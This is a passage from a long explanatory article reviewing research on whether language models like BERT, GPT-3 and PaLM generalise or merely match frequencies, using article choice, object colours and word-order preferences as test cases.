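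Over-representing writers' "errors" in a test can widen the difference between a model's agreement with annotators and its agreement with writers. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all annotators choose the usual article in 1,000 gaps and writers use it in 900. If both sizes of BERT always give the usual article, they match the annotators in every gap and the writers in 90%. If the test keeps the 100 gaps where the writers differed but only 233 of the others, 30% of its items are "errors". Both models still match the annotators every time, but their agreement with the writers falls to 70%. The selection accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points between the two scores.

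The paper gives no figures for how strongly the errors of BERT Base and BERT Large overlap. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines a harsher version of the procedure, in which a program repeatedly removes the items that are easy for a model. It covers 18 models and four tests of reading and reasoning. Filtering with strong models made the remaining items harder for nearly all the models, and hardest for those built on the same pre-trained network as the filter. In one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. BERT Base and BERT Large are separate pre-trained networks, so their errors may overlap less than in the worst cases in that study.

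Phang and colleagues also found that annotators agreed less on the remaining items. If the same happened with the articles, the test contains more contested gaps than ordinary English does, and the overall scores give them too much weight. But selection doesn't explain the switch, because it directly lowers BERT's agreement with the corpus, and on the contested items BERT was closer to the corpus.

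Researchers can correct for such selection by weighting each item. Here, an item that BERT Base got wrong would count about a third as much as in a plain average (10% divided by 30%), and an item it got right would count about 1.3 times as much (90% divided by 70%). The image-rating study made a similar correction because its researchers had chosen the images by the automatic judge's scores. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* reports that without the correction, one estimate of the judge's bias would have been off by more than 0.38 on the rating scale.

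### What the agreement still supports

Language depends on shared conventions, so a consensus of speakers may still be the best available measure of the norm. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that pooled answers vary much less than individual ones, though they can still differ from the truth. BERT's close agreement with speakers when they are unanimous is good evidence that it has mostly learned the norm for English articles. But it doesn't follow that BERT holds the norm as an abstraction.

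The predictor in the worked example also has to generalise to some extent. It must estimate which article writers use most in each context, and nearly every test passage is a new context with no count of its own. To estimate a frequency for it, the model must treat it as similar to contexts in its training data. Counts of neighbouring words alone should often fail, since the right article can depend on an earlier sentence.

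The BERT results rule out verbatim memorisation of the answers, and they make it unlikely that frequency matching with short n-grams fully explains BERT's performance. Nobody ran an n-gram model on the same items, so it is unclear how many it would get right. BERT could still be generalising from exemplars, applying a rule, or combining frequencies for familiar phrases with broader similarities elsewhere.

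### Whether likeness to people is a sign of abstraction

The test relies on another assumption, that a model which behaves more like people is more likely to have general knowledge like theirs. Work on reading suggests that this depends heavily on the behaviour. People read predictable words faster, so researchers compare the time readers spend on each word with the word's surprisal in a language model:

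$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding words})$$

Surprisal is 1 bit for a word with a probability of one half and about 10 bits for a word with a probability of one in a thousand. For years, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026), Oh and Linzen describe how this relationship reversed from about 2022. Newer models predict words so well that their surprisal values greatly understate how surprising the text is to readers.

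Rare words account for much of the reason larger models predict reading times less well. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) compared four families of models with four sets of reading times and sorted the words into fifths by frequency. Larger models did worst relative to smaller ones on the rarest fifth, where they predicted the words too accurately and so underestimated the reading times. In Pythia, a family of models whose snapshots from different stages of training are public, the fit to reading times improved for about the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and then declined.

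Oh and Linzen attribute the difference to memory. A child has heard at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion tokens and retains most of what it saw. It can predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which many readers can't. This gives some support to the reasoning behind the BERT study, since memorised facts seem to make a model less like people.

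Judged by reading times, a model can become more like people by behaving more like a table of frequencies. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) counted word sequences in six large corpora and found that the frequencies of single words and bigrams were more closely related to reading times than those of longer sequences. The Pythia models matched readers best at around the point in training when their predictions most resembled simple n-gram counts. Frequency matching is one of the explanations that agreement with annotators should rule out.

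People also break rules. They often accept "The keys on the table is rusty", because "table" is singular and stands next to the verb, and Oh and Linzen note that transformers make far fewer errors of this kind. A model that applied the rule perfectly would look less human on such sentences. A more human-like design does not guarantee more human-like output either. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports both effects in its title. The result can also depend on which layer of the network researchers test. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites a study of 30 models in which the middle layers matched reading times better than the final layer did, although that study picked the best layer separately for each dataset.

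Filling gaps resembles the article test more than reading does, and larger models do better at it. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each with at least 100 people's answers for the next word. Among Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the larger ones generally ranked people's answers more accurately. They also followed n-grams less closely. The correlation between a model's predictions and the frequencies of five-word sequences fell from 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for the largest. The human answers correlated with those frequencies at only 0.18. In this task, models become more human-like as they rely less on local word counts, as the BERT argument requires. However, the counts came from Wikipedia as a proxy corpus, and even the best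 model assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to answers that three-quarters of people chose.

Judgements of whether a sentence sounds acceptable show a similar trend. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, predicted people's ratings of 1,450 sentences with the formula

$$\text{acceptability} \propto \frac{p - \beta u + \gamma}{\ell}$$

where p is the log probability that the model gives the sentence, u is the log probability based on the frequency of each word alone, and ℓ is the sentence's length. The number β sets how much of the word-frequency effect to subtract, and γ adjusts for length. Larger models matched people better and needed a smaller β, because they predict rare words better from context. The same ability makes larger models worse at matching reading times. Likeness to people is therefore weak evidence for abstraction unless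 researchers also know what the human behaviour depends on.

### Requirements for a sound test

When a model is compared with both annotators and a corpus, the two sources should be equally noisy. The simplest way to achieve this is to compare the model with one randomly chosen annotator and one writer, after checking how reliable each is. Tjuatja and colleagues measured the reliability of people's ratings by splitting the raters at random into two groups, whose scores correlated at 0.860. No model can be expected to match people's ratings much better than that. Corpora are harder to split because each sentence has only one writer, but researchers can pool many sentences of the same kind. More annotators per item would also help, since five answers give a poor estimate of how much speakers disagree.

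Researchers should also find out why annotators disagree. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, criticises the habit of assuming that each item has one true answer and treating all variation as error. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, found that 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which an earlier study had labelled ungrammatical. Asking the same person twice can help separate real differences between speakers from inattention, but *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that language researchers very rarely report doing so.

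The model and the people also need to do the same task. In the earlier study that Hu and colleagues re-examined, the models answered freely while people pressed one of two keys. When the models received the same instructions as the people, an apparent bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of the four models. The article study has a similar problem because BERT had far more preparation for the zero article than the annotators did.

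To test frequency matching, researchers need counts from the model's actual training text. Michaelov and Levy could get these for Pythia because its training corpus is public and a search tool can count any word sequence in it. Testing BERT's article predictions would require counts from both the pre-training text and the fine-tuning examples, showing which article occurs most often with the words around each gap.

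Researchers should also run the same test on a baseline learner without abstractions, such as an n-gram model or a program that copies the article used in the most similar training passages. If the baseline also agreed more with unanimous annotators than with writers, the pattern could not count as evidence of abstraction. Researchers have used simulated learners in this way to study the order in which models learn.

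The test most needs items on which people and the corpus differ systematically. When four annotators choose "the" and one writer used "a", the writer may have made an unusual choice. Such noise can't explain cases where most people give one answer and the training text as a whole favours another. The colours of objects may provide such cases, because people learn that bananas are yellow by seeing them, whatever colours writers mention.

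## Typical colours of objects: people, text counts and model size

People seldom write down what their readers already know, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. A writer who mentions a banana has little reason to add that it is yellow, but may well mention that it is green, because that tells the reader it isn't ripe. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google Books, a huge collection of scanned books.

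People and text differ systematically on the typical colours of objects, which they did not in the article test. A model that reproduces text frequencies should therefore get the colour of bananas wrong in a predictable way.

Speakers also tend to leave out an object's typical colour. In *Color interpretation is guided by informativity expectations* (2022), Rohde and Rubio-Fernández describe experiments in which people who hear "banana" look at other yellow things, such as a lemon. The typical colour evidently comes to mind, but speakers name colours mainly when they are informative, as with clothes. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) cites a similar finding about parents, who mostly use adjectives to tell children what is unusual about a thing.

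### Colour ratings and colour counts

Paik and colleagues built a dataset, CoDa, of the colours people think things are. It covers 521 objects that are common in both photographs and Wikipedia. Paid annotators saw the name of an object and rated, from 1 to 5, how often it comes in each of the 11 basic English colours (red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink, black, white, grey and brown). The researchers converted each person's ratings into shares that add up to 1, then averaged them. The averages for a carrot included 0.797 for orange and 0.023 for brown. Every batch of 25 objects included spinach, and the researchers rejected the batch if the annotator rated spinach as half green or less. They also removed ten ratings that ran against the average, including one from someone who had apparently confused a stop sign with a traffic light.

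A clustering program and some manual labelling divided the objects into 198 with a single typical colour (carrots), 208 with a few (apples) and 115 that can be almost any colour (shirts, cars).

For the text, they counted how often each colour word came directly before the name of the object. The share of a colour c for an object o is

$$P(c \mid o) = \frac{\text{count}(c, o)}{\sum_{c'} \text{count}(c', o)}$$

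where the sum runs over all 11 colours. If green and yellow were the only colours that writers used for bananas, Google Books would make bananas about 81% green and 19% yellow.

The counts confirm that writers leave out obvious colours. In Google Books, a colour word came before 5.6% of the mentions of single-colour objects and 20.3% of the mentions of any-colour objects. But text still gives some information about typical colours. The colour mentioned most often with an object matched the annotators' top colour for 43.9% of the single-colour objects, while a random guess would be right 9% of the time.

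### Smaller models and the text

Paik and colleagues tested 14 language models from three families released in 2019, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They gave each model sentences such as "Most apples are" and recorded the probability of each colour. They compared these probabilities with the ratings and the counts using the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sources rank the same items. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, but studies of CoDa multiply it by 100, so 100 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Paik and colleagues' summary figure averages the Spearman correlation with Kendall's, another rank correlation.

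On this summary figure, the models scored 40 to 43 when compared with people, depending on the group of objects, and about 63 when compared with the Google Books counts of word pairs. The counts scored 38 to 43 when compared with people, so the models matched people's judgements of colour about as well as the counts did.

Both targets here pool many judgements, so the objection that a vote is easier to match than a single writer is much weaker. The text counts for a typical object run into the millions. The procedure also favoured agreement with people, because Paik and colleagues tried several templates for the test sentence and, for each object, kept the one that brought the model closest to the human ratings. Even so, the models matched the text counts more closely than the human ratings.

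Paik and colleagues blamed the training text and concluded that learning from text alone limits what a model can know. As a check, they tested CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. CLIP does not predict words, so they trained a small extra network on 311 of the objects to extract colours from each model's internal numbers. On objects the extra network had not seen, CLIP scored 63.9 for agreement with people, against 54.0 for GPT-2 and 54.9 for RoBERTa. These scores measure how easily colours can be extracted by a network trained on human ratings, so they can't be compared directly with the models' own answers.

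### The reversal in larger models

The largest text-only model in that study had 1.5 billion parameters. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues repeated the test with models of up to 540 billion parameters. The two main families were Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3, whose sizes were estimated by people outside the company. Both families are now several generations old.

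Every model received the same prompt, "It is known that most bananas have the color", with the object changed each time, and the researchers recorded the probability of each of the 11 colours as the next word. In some runs they first gave the model five example objects from CoDa with the annotators' top colour filled in. They measured how often the model's most probable colour matched the annotators' top colour, and calculated Spearman correlations with the human ratings and with the Google Books counts. The counts alone matched the annotators' top colour for 36.3% of all objects, and their correlation with the human ratings was 44.2.

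| Model | Parameters (billions) | No examples: people | No examples: text | Five examples: people | Five examples: text | Five examples: top colour right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 | 34.7 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 62.0 | 43.8% |
| PaLM | 62 | 33.5 | 64.4 | 61.9 | 61.1 | 58.2% |
| PaLM | 540 | 46.0 | 66.3 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 64.9% |
| GPT-3 ada | 0.35 | 20.3 | 48.8 | 25.4 | 42.2 | 20.5% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3 | 27.8 | 58.0 | 37.1 | 51.9 | 28.8% |
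| GPT-3 curie | 6.7 | 41.0 | 63.5 | 47.1 | 57.1 | 42.4% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175 | 52.8 | 65.0 | 62.3 | 55.9 | 63.1% |

(The paper's main table and its appendix disagree on a few of these correlations, but not on which of the two is higher.)

With five examples, the smaller models agreed more with the text counts and the largest ones more with people. The improvement was greatest on single-colour objects, where reporting bias should do the most harm. GPT-3 davinci gave the right colour for 82.3% of them and PaLM-540B for 80.8%, compared with 43.9% for the text counts. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's errors at random and found only one clear mistake, red for picnic baskets. The others were arguable, such as yellow for mangoes and black for scorpions, where the annotators had said orange and brown.

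A reversal as models grow is stronger evidence than a single comparison. Liu and colleagues scored all the models against the same ratings and the same counts, so a flaw in either would affect the small PaLM as well as the large one. Noisy ratings would lower every model's agreement with people, but they could not by themselves explain why the small model is closer to the text and the large one closer to people. If the models were matching frequencies, the larger ones should also agree more with the counts, because they fit their training text better. Instead, between the smallest and the largest PaLM, agreement with the counts fell by about 2 points while agreement with people rose by almost 14.

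This reasoning depends on different sizes of a model sharing their training text, as they usually do, and it works best for PaLM. In GPT-3, davinci's training data ran to June 2021 and that of the smaller versions only to October 2019, so size was not the only difference. The third family, Google's T5, showed no clear reversal. With five examples, its largest version, at 11 billion parameters, scored 53.4 against people's answers and 54.1 against text counts.

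### Effects of the prompt

The reversal occurs only when the models are given examples. Without them, every PaLM and GPT-3 model agreed more with the text than with people, and agreement with the text kept rising with model size, as frequency matching predicts. Anyone who ran only this version of the test would have concluded that the larger models also followed the text.

Five examples cannot teach a model the colours of 500 other objects, so the large models must already have had that information. The examples probably made it clearer that the task was to name the typical colour. Part of the effect of size may therefore come from larger models making better use of examples, rather than knowing more about the typical colours of objects.

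The two kinds of score also measure different things. A rank correlation gives the order of pink, blue and purple carrots as much weight as the fact that carrots are orange. Without examples, GPT-3 davinci gave the right colour for 71.2% of the single-colour objects, far more than the counts did, although its ranking of all 11 colours was closer to the text's. The model may have learned the typical colour and ordered the others largely by how common their names are.

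A rough calculation suggests that the text still influenced the largest model. The partial correlation measures how closely a model M follows people P once we remove whatever both share with the text T:

$$r_{MP \cdot T} = \frac{r_{MP} - r_{MT}\, r_{PT}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{MT}^2)(1 - r_{PT}^2)}}$$

Based on the five-example figures in the table and a correlation of 0.442 between people and text, the link with people that the counts can't explain is 0.36 for PaLM-8B and 0.55 for PaLM-540B. The link with the counts that agreement with people can't explain falls only slightly, from 0.51 for the smaller model to 0.46 for the larger. These values are approximate because the published correlations are averages over objects. On these figures, the larger model gained knowledge that the word counts lack but still followed the counts to a large extent.

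The choice of prompt also affects comparisons between the two studies. RoBERTa's larger version named the right colour for 37.6% of objects when Paik and colleagues chose the best template for each object. With the single fixed prompt it scored 7.3%, which is below chance, and with five examples it scored 15.4%. The older models' published scores therefore make the gap between them and the larger models look smaller than it is. Rewording the prompt made less difference to GPT-3 davinci, whose accuracy without examples was 55.5% with the standard prompt and 62.2% with the best paraphrase.

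### Google Books as a proxy corpus

Google Books is only a proxy for the text these models trained on, and colour counts vary between corpora. Those from Google Books and Wikipedia correlate at only 66.5. A model that perfectly reproduced the frequencies in its own training text might therefore score no more than 60 or 70 against Google Books, which is roughly what the larger models score.

The reversal with size doesn't fully answer this objection. If the web pages in PaLM's training text described colours more typically than books do, a larger PaLM could move towards people by matching its own training text better. Liu and colleagues doubt that the difference between corpora is big enough to bring accuracy on single-colour objects to 80%. The other corpus they had counts for makes it look less likely, since the colour Wikipedia mentions most often with an object is right for only 23.3%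 of all objects. But this is still a judgement, because nobody counted the colours in PaLM's training text. Researchers can now use counts from the training text itself when they test open models. *The COUNT* (2026) comes with n-gram counts for all of Dolma 3, a public training corpus.

A more serious problem is that the counts only cover a colour directly before a noun, as in "yellow banana", and miss "bananas are yellow when ripe" or a description spread over two sentences. Encyclopaedias and children's books, for example, sometimes state an object's typical colour. A prompt that begins "It is known that most bananas" resembles such a sentence, so a large model might answer by recalling one, and larger models can store more rare sentences. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

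They also varied the first word of the description given to GPT-3 davinci, with no examples in the prompt. The model gave the typical colour for 55.5% of objects after "most", 49.9% after "all", 27.3% after "some", 22.5% after "few" and 14.0% after "no". So it did not simply produce the colour it associated most strongly with the object. It may have learned what "most" and "few" mean, which would be general knowledge, or it may have learned that "most bananas" tends to occur near "yellow" and "some bananas" near other colours. Counts of longer n-grams in the training text could help to separate these explanations, but nobody has published them for GPT-3.

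Blind people are a useful comparison because they too have to learn colours from language. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted ones did. Most blind people know that school buses are yellow, which they could only have learned by being told. A large language model is trained on vastly more text than anyone hears, so it has far more chances to encounter explicit statements of an object's colour. Its success with bananas may come from remembering such statements, which a person exposed to less language would lack.

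### Tests on more recent models

Hauptman and colleagues avoided this problem by asking how many colours an object is likely to have, which texts rarely state directly. They asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 about 60 man-made objects in 30 pairs. In each pair, colours help one object do its job (such as a fairy tale book) and are irrelevant or distracting in the other (such as an instruction manual). Both groups of people and GPT-4 said the first kind would have more colours. Individual blind participants' answers correlated with the average sighted answers at 0.59, and GPT-4's answers correlated with those of individuals in both groups at about 0.5.

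This is better evidence of generalisation than naming the colour of a banana, since few books mention how many colours a manual has. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 reasoned from the object's purpose, as the blind participants did in their explanations, or from the object's similarity to others it had read about. Some answers were odd, including a very high number for scrapbooking tape. GPT-4's differences within each pair correlated at 0.6 with the blind group's but at only 0.23 with the sighted group's, which is too low to distinguish from chance with 30 pairs.

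Hauptman and colleagues cite a 2025 study of simple colour naming by Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, in which smaller models answer "green" for bananas while current models agree with sighted people. They add that GPT-4 answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls. The effect of size therefore seems to hold beyond PaLM and GPT-3.

*Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) tested shades instead of colour names. GPT-4 rated how strongly it associated each of 71 colours with each of 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice". The prompt gave each colour as a hex code, the six-character code that web designers use. GPT-4's ratings correlated strongly with those of 720 students. Mukherjee and colleagues think it learned from wider patterns across words, objects and situations, and not just from which colour words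 appear next to which nouns. They also point out that the code of web pages is full of hex codes surrounded by ordinary text. A model could learn from these that bananas are yellow even if no sentence said so, so counts of colour words underestimate the colour information in its training text. The study did not compare GPT-4's ratings with text counts, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from frequencies.

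Models trained on images as well as text do not always give human-like answers. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested such models with a board game in which players match words to squares of colour. The models agreed with people about bananas and pumpkins, but some chose the same blue square for apples, axolotls and toads.

Colour may also be one of the easier kinds of reporting bias to overcome. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied what people leave out of image captions, such as where things are, how many there are and what is missing. Only about 0.1% of the captions in one large collection described a spatial relation visible in the image. Across 32 versions of a CLIP-type model, more data and more parameters brought little or no improvement on spatial relations, negation and time, but helped somewhat with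 counting. They set colours aside because colour words combine regularly with nouns. Black is roughly the same colour on a shoe as on a horse, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". These models learn from images, so the result doesn't transfer directly to text-only models, but it is a reason not to expect larger models to correct every bias in text.

### Published ratings in the training text

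Once researchers put a dataset online, a later model may agree with annotators because its training data included their ratings. This probably didn't happen in the 2022 colour study. CoDa came out in October 2021, after the cut-off for GPT-3's training data, and PaLM, whose cut-off is unknown, did about as well as GPT-3. CoDa has now been online for years, so current models may have been trained on it.

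In *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* (2025), Kello, Bruna and Thao tested whether models recall ratings of this kind. They asked three GPT models and a Gemini model to rate 390 English words on 11 properties, such as how pleasant or concrete a word is. Average human ratings for all 11 were already public. Each model rated every word ten times, in a different random list each time. For the newer models, about half of the correlations with the human ratings were above 0.9.

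The published averages have at least two decimal places, and the prompt allowed decimals, but the models mostly answered in whole or half points and never reproduced a published figure. This alone is weak evidence against recall, because a model could remember a word's approximate score and round it. Other results are harder to explain that way. The models' ratings tended to vary more from list to list for words on which people disagreed more. The other words in a list also affected the ratings. In a second experiment, on how far words involve the senses and parts of the body, Kello and colleagues compared the lists from the original human study with new lists that grouped words of similar visual strength. The average correlation for vision rose from 0.35 with the original lists to 0.61 with the new ones, whereas recall should work at least as well with the original lists.

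They also asked the models to estimate how many milliseconds people take to read each word aloud. Psychologists have published such times for decades, so a model that relied on recall should do well. The estimates explained only 10% to 15% of the variation in the human times, while four simple properties of the words, including length and frequency, explained 34%.

Other evidence shows that leakage does occur. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models and four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions and scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. However, questionnaires appear in many places online, and knowing the questions is different from knowing the average answers of thousands of people.

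Ratings that no model can have seen avoid the problem. In one test, *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* compared GPT-4 with human ratings of iconicity (how far a word's form resembles its meaning) that were published after the model was trained. GPT-4's agreement with these ratings could not be due to leakage, and it did not depend on whether a word was in an older iconicity dataset. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a practical guide from 2026, warns that a model may do well on the words in a public dataset and badly on others, and recommends collecting new human ratings for at least several hundred words. A similar test for colours would need new objects as well as new annotators, because a model trained on CoDa could repeat its answers for the original 521 objects.

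## Word order: pairs of nouns and pairs of adjectives

A model could do well on the colour tests by knowing facts about objects, such as the colour of bananas, rather than by knowing English. Word order is a purer test of language. "Bread and butter" and "butter and bread" contain the same words and mean the same thing, so no fact about food explains why English speakers strongly prefer the first. They may prefer it because they have heard it far more often, or because they follow a general tendency, such as putting short words before long ones.

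Two studies have used word order to test whether language models memorise or generalise. *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences* (Houghton, Sagae and Morgan, 2025) found that models order pairs of nouns according to how often writers have used each order, with no sign of a general preference. *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024) found that models can usually order a pair of adjectives correctly even before they have seen that pair in training. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the noun study tested only pairs that the models had probably seen many times.

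### How people order familiar and new pairs

The noun study builds on an experiment with people. Morgan and Levy (2016), in *Abstract knowledge versus direct experience in processing of binomial expressions*, wanted to know how far people rely on having met a particular pair before. They measured this experience by relative frequency, the share of a pair's uses in which A comes before B:

$$\text{relative frequency} = \frac{\text{count}(A \text{ and } B)}{\text{count}(A \text{ and } B) + \text{count}(B \text{ and } A)}$$

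The sum in the denominator is the pair's overall frequency. A pair can be rare and still strongly favour one order, or be common and appear in either order, like "radio and television".

General preferences also apply to pairs that nobody has used, so counts can't measure them. Morgan and Levy estimated them with a logistic regression instead. They started from 20 tendencies that linguists had proposed and kept the seven that best predicted the order of several hundred pairs from corpora.

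| Tendency | Example |
|---|---|
| The more general word comes first | boards and two-by-fours |
| The word closer to the speaker comes first (living things before objects, for instance) | deer and trees |
| The more powerful comes first | clergymen and parishioners |
| Events come in the order in which they happen | achieved and maintained |
| The second word does not end in a stressed syllable | abused and neglected |
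| The more frequent word comes first | bride and groom |
| The shorter word comes first | abused and neglected |

The formula adds up the tendencies for and against an order, giving more weight to the stronger ones, and turns the total into a probability. It predicts the usual order for 77% of the pairs in its own training data and 71% of 42 other common pairs. One of its errors is "ladies and gentlemen", which goes against the tendency to put men before women but is much more common than the reverse because it is a conventional form of address. Researchers can use cases like this to distinguish the effect of experience with a particular pair from that of a general preference.

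The participants saw those 42 common pairs and 42 new ones, such as "bishops and seamstresses". None of the new pairs appears in either order in the Google Books counts, which cover nearly 500 billion words but leave out any sequence with fewer than 40 occurrences. Morgan and Levy estimate that a college-age speaker has at most a 3% chance of having heard any given new pair.

In one experiment, 75 people saw each sentence with the pair in both orders and chose the version that sounded more natural. The formula's estimate of general preference predicted their choices for the new pairs. It also helped predict their choices for the common pairs, but relative frequency was a stronger predictor. In another experiment, 400 people read the sentences one word at a time, pressing a button to see the next word. Morgan and Levy added up the reading times from the first word of the pair to the third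 word after the pair, so that the total covered the same words in either order. People read the new pairs faster in the order the formula favoured. For the common pairs, only relative frequency had a detectable effect on reading time.

The experiments therefore give conflicting results on whether general preferences still matter for common pairs, and Morgan and Levy do not settle the question. They propose that people gradually shift from general preferences to experience as they meet a pair more often. The 2016 experiments tested only pairs at the two ends of this range, but Houghton and colleagues cite later work by Morgan and Levy in which people relied substantially on general preferences for pairs that are rare but not new.

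### Noun pairs in eight language models

Houghton and colleagues took 594 noun pairs from a dataset by Morgan and Levy, which gives the general ordering preference for each pair, calculated with the formula, and the pair's frequencies in Google Books. They tested eight next-word models, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a version of Llama 3 (70 billion).

To score an order, they put the words "Next item:" in front of it, so that the model had something from which to predict the first noun, and multiplied the probabilities of the three words:

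$$P(\text{bread and butter}) = P(\text{bread}) \times P(\text{and} \mid \text{bread}) \times P(\text{butter} \mid \text{bread and})$$

(Each probability also depends on the "Next item:" prefix.) They did the same for "butter and bread" and took the logarithm of the ratio between the two results, always putting the alphabetical order on top as a neutral choice. If a model gave "bread and butter" a probability of 0.000008 and "butter and bread" 0.0000004, the ratio would be 20 and its natural logarithm about 3. A value of 0 means no preference, and a negative value means a preference for the non-alphabetical order.

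They then fitted a regression for each model:

$$\text{log odds} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G + \beta_2 O + \beta_3 F + \beta_4 (F \times G) + \beta_5 (F \times O)$$

G is the general preference, O the observed relative frequency, and F the logarithm of the pair's overall frequency. G and O are on the same scale, so their coefficients are directly comparable. If a model behaved like people, β₁ would be positive because general preferences would affect the order, and β₄ would be negative because those preferences would matter less for frequent pairs.

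The observed order had a clear effect in all eight models, and a stronger one for frequent pairs. Houghton and colleagues found no effect of the general preference, overall or among the rarer pairs, regardless of model size. They conclude that the models rely on the statistics of their input in cases like "alibis and excuses", where people would fall back on general knowledge.

The absence of a general preference is more striking because Google Books is only a proxy for the models' training text. Writers' orders partly result from general preferences, so the two predictors overlap (they correlate at 0.59 in Morgan and Levy's 42 common pairs). When a regression includes a noisy measure of one influence, a second predictor that overlaps with it usually picks up some of the effect that the first one misses. The general preference did not look important, even though this alone could have made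 it look so.

A more serious problem is that a pair can be rare for a person and common for a model. Houghton and colleagues say that their rarest pairs include some that a college-age speaker would have heard only once. Morgan and Levy estimate that such a speaker has met at most 350 million words. Llama 3's training text has 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, so a pair used at the same rate would occur in it about 30,000 times. Even GPT-2's training text, at about 40 gigabytes or 7 billion words, would contain the pair about 20 times. These figures are rough, but they show that the models needed a general preference for hardly any of the study's pairs. Houghton and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a model that has learned no general preference from one that has learned it but doesn't use it for pairs it has seen.

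The effect of observed order is also imperfect evidence of memory for particular pairs. The formula gets roughly a quarter of orders wrong, so it may miss some general tendencies that writers follow. If a model had learned one of these tendencies, its choices would match the observed order, and the match would appear in the regression as an effect of the model's experience with the pair.

The comparison with people also has weaknesses. Morgan and Levy's participants saw the pairs in full sentences, while the models saw them preceded only by "Next item:". Houghton and colleagues point out that phrases like "bread and butter" are probably easier to memorise than longer or more flexible ones, because they are short and fixed.

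### Later work on noun pairs and fixed phrases

Houghton and colleagues planned to test new pairs on OLMo, a family of models with public training data, but no such test appears to have been published by December 2026. In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent phrases like "pick up". They trained a simple classifier to recognise "up" as an ordinary preposition from a model's internal numbers, then applied it to "up" after a verb. The more frequent the phrase was, and the more predictable "up" was after its verb, the less "up" resembled the ordinary preposition. This held for OLMo 3 and for small models trained on about as much text as a person hears. They take this as a sign that models store frequent phrases more or less whole, with no sharp line between stored phrases and ones built from their parts. The result fits the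 strong effect of frequency on noun pairs, but it doesn't show how a model would order a pair that was not in its training data.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, extended the noun test to eight languages, including German and Chinese. They found the words for 75 pairs of concepts, such as men and women, in each language, which gave 600 word pairs. For each pair, they compared the share of each order in a large web corpus with the share implied by a model's probabilities. They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using four differently worded prompts.

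The models usually favoured the more common order, but they were less accurate about how much more common it was. In Indonesian and Turkish, for example, they often favoured it too strongly or too weakly. Agreement was closest in Chinese and Japanese, partly because many pairs in those corpora have an almost fixed order, so a model that always picks the more common order also gets the proportions nearly right.

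Exact frequency matching should reproduce the margins too, so these models aren't simply matching counts from the web corpora. A general preference could explain the mismatch, but so could the prompt, which affects a model's probabilities, or differences between the web corpora and the training text they stand in for. Yang and colleagues didn't measure general preferences or test any unseen pairs, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

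### Pairs of adjectives and exact training counts

English speakers say "large wooden box" rather than "wooden large box". The second is also grammatical, and context can make it preferable, as in "Take a wooden large box, not a plastic one". To explain the usual order, linguists have proposed that adjectives of size come before those of colour or material, that more subjective adjectives come earlier, and that the adjective most closely associated with the noun stands next to it. According to Jumelet and colleagues, the best combination of such factors accounts for only about 71% of the orders people use.

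They collected 9,396 sentences in which two adjectives describe one noun, with 2,341 different adjectives. The sentences came from a 100-million-word mixture of Wikipedia, books and transcribed speech. They made a second version of each sentence with the adjectives swapped, correcting "a" or "an" where necessary. For example, "Peter received a full athletic scholarship" became "Peter received an athletic full scholarship".

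The preference score is the difference between the log probabilities of the two orders:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{large wooden box}) - \log P(\text{wooden large box})$$

Suppose a model gives the first phrase a probability of 0.000002 and the second 0.00000001. The first is 200 times as likely, so the score is about 5.3. If the writer wrote "large wooden box", any score above 0 counts as correct. Jumelet and colleagues calculated the score once with only "The" before the phrase and once with the preceding part of the sentence. Most of the difference between the two phrases' probabilities comes from the second adjective, because a model gives "large" a very low probability after "wooden".

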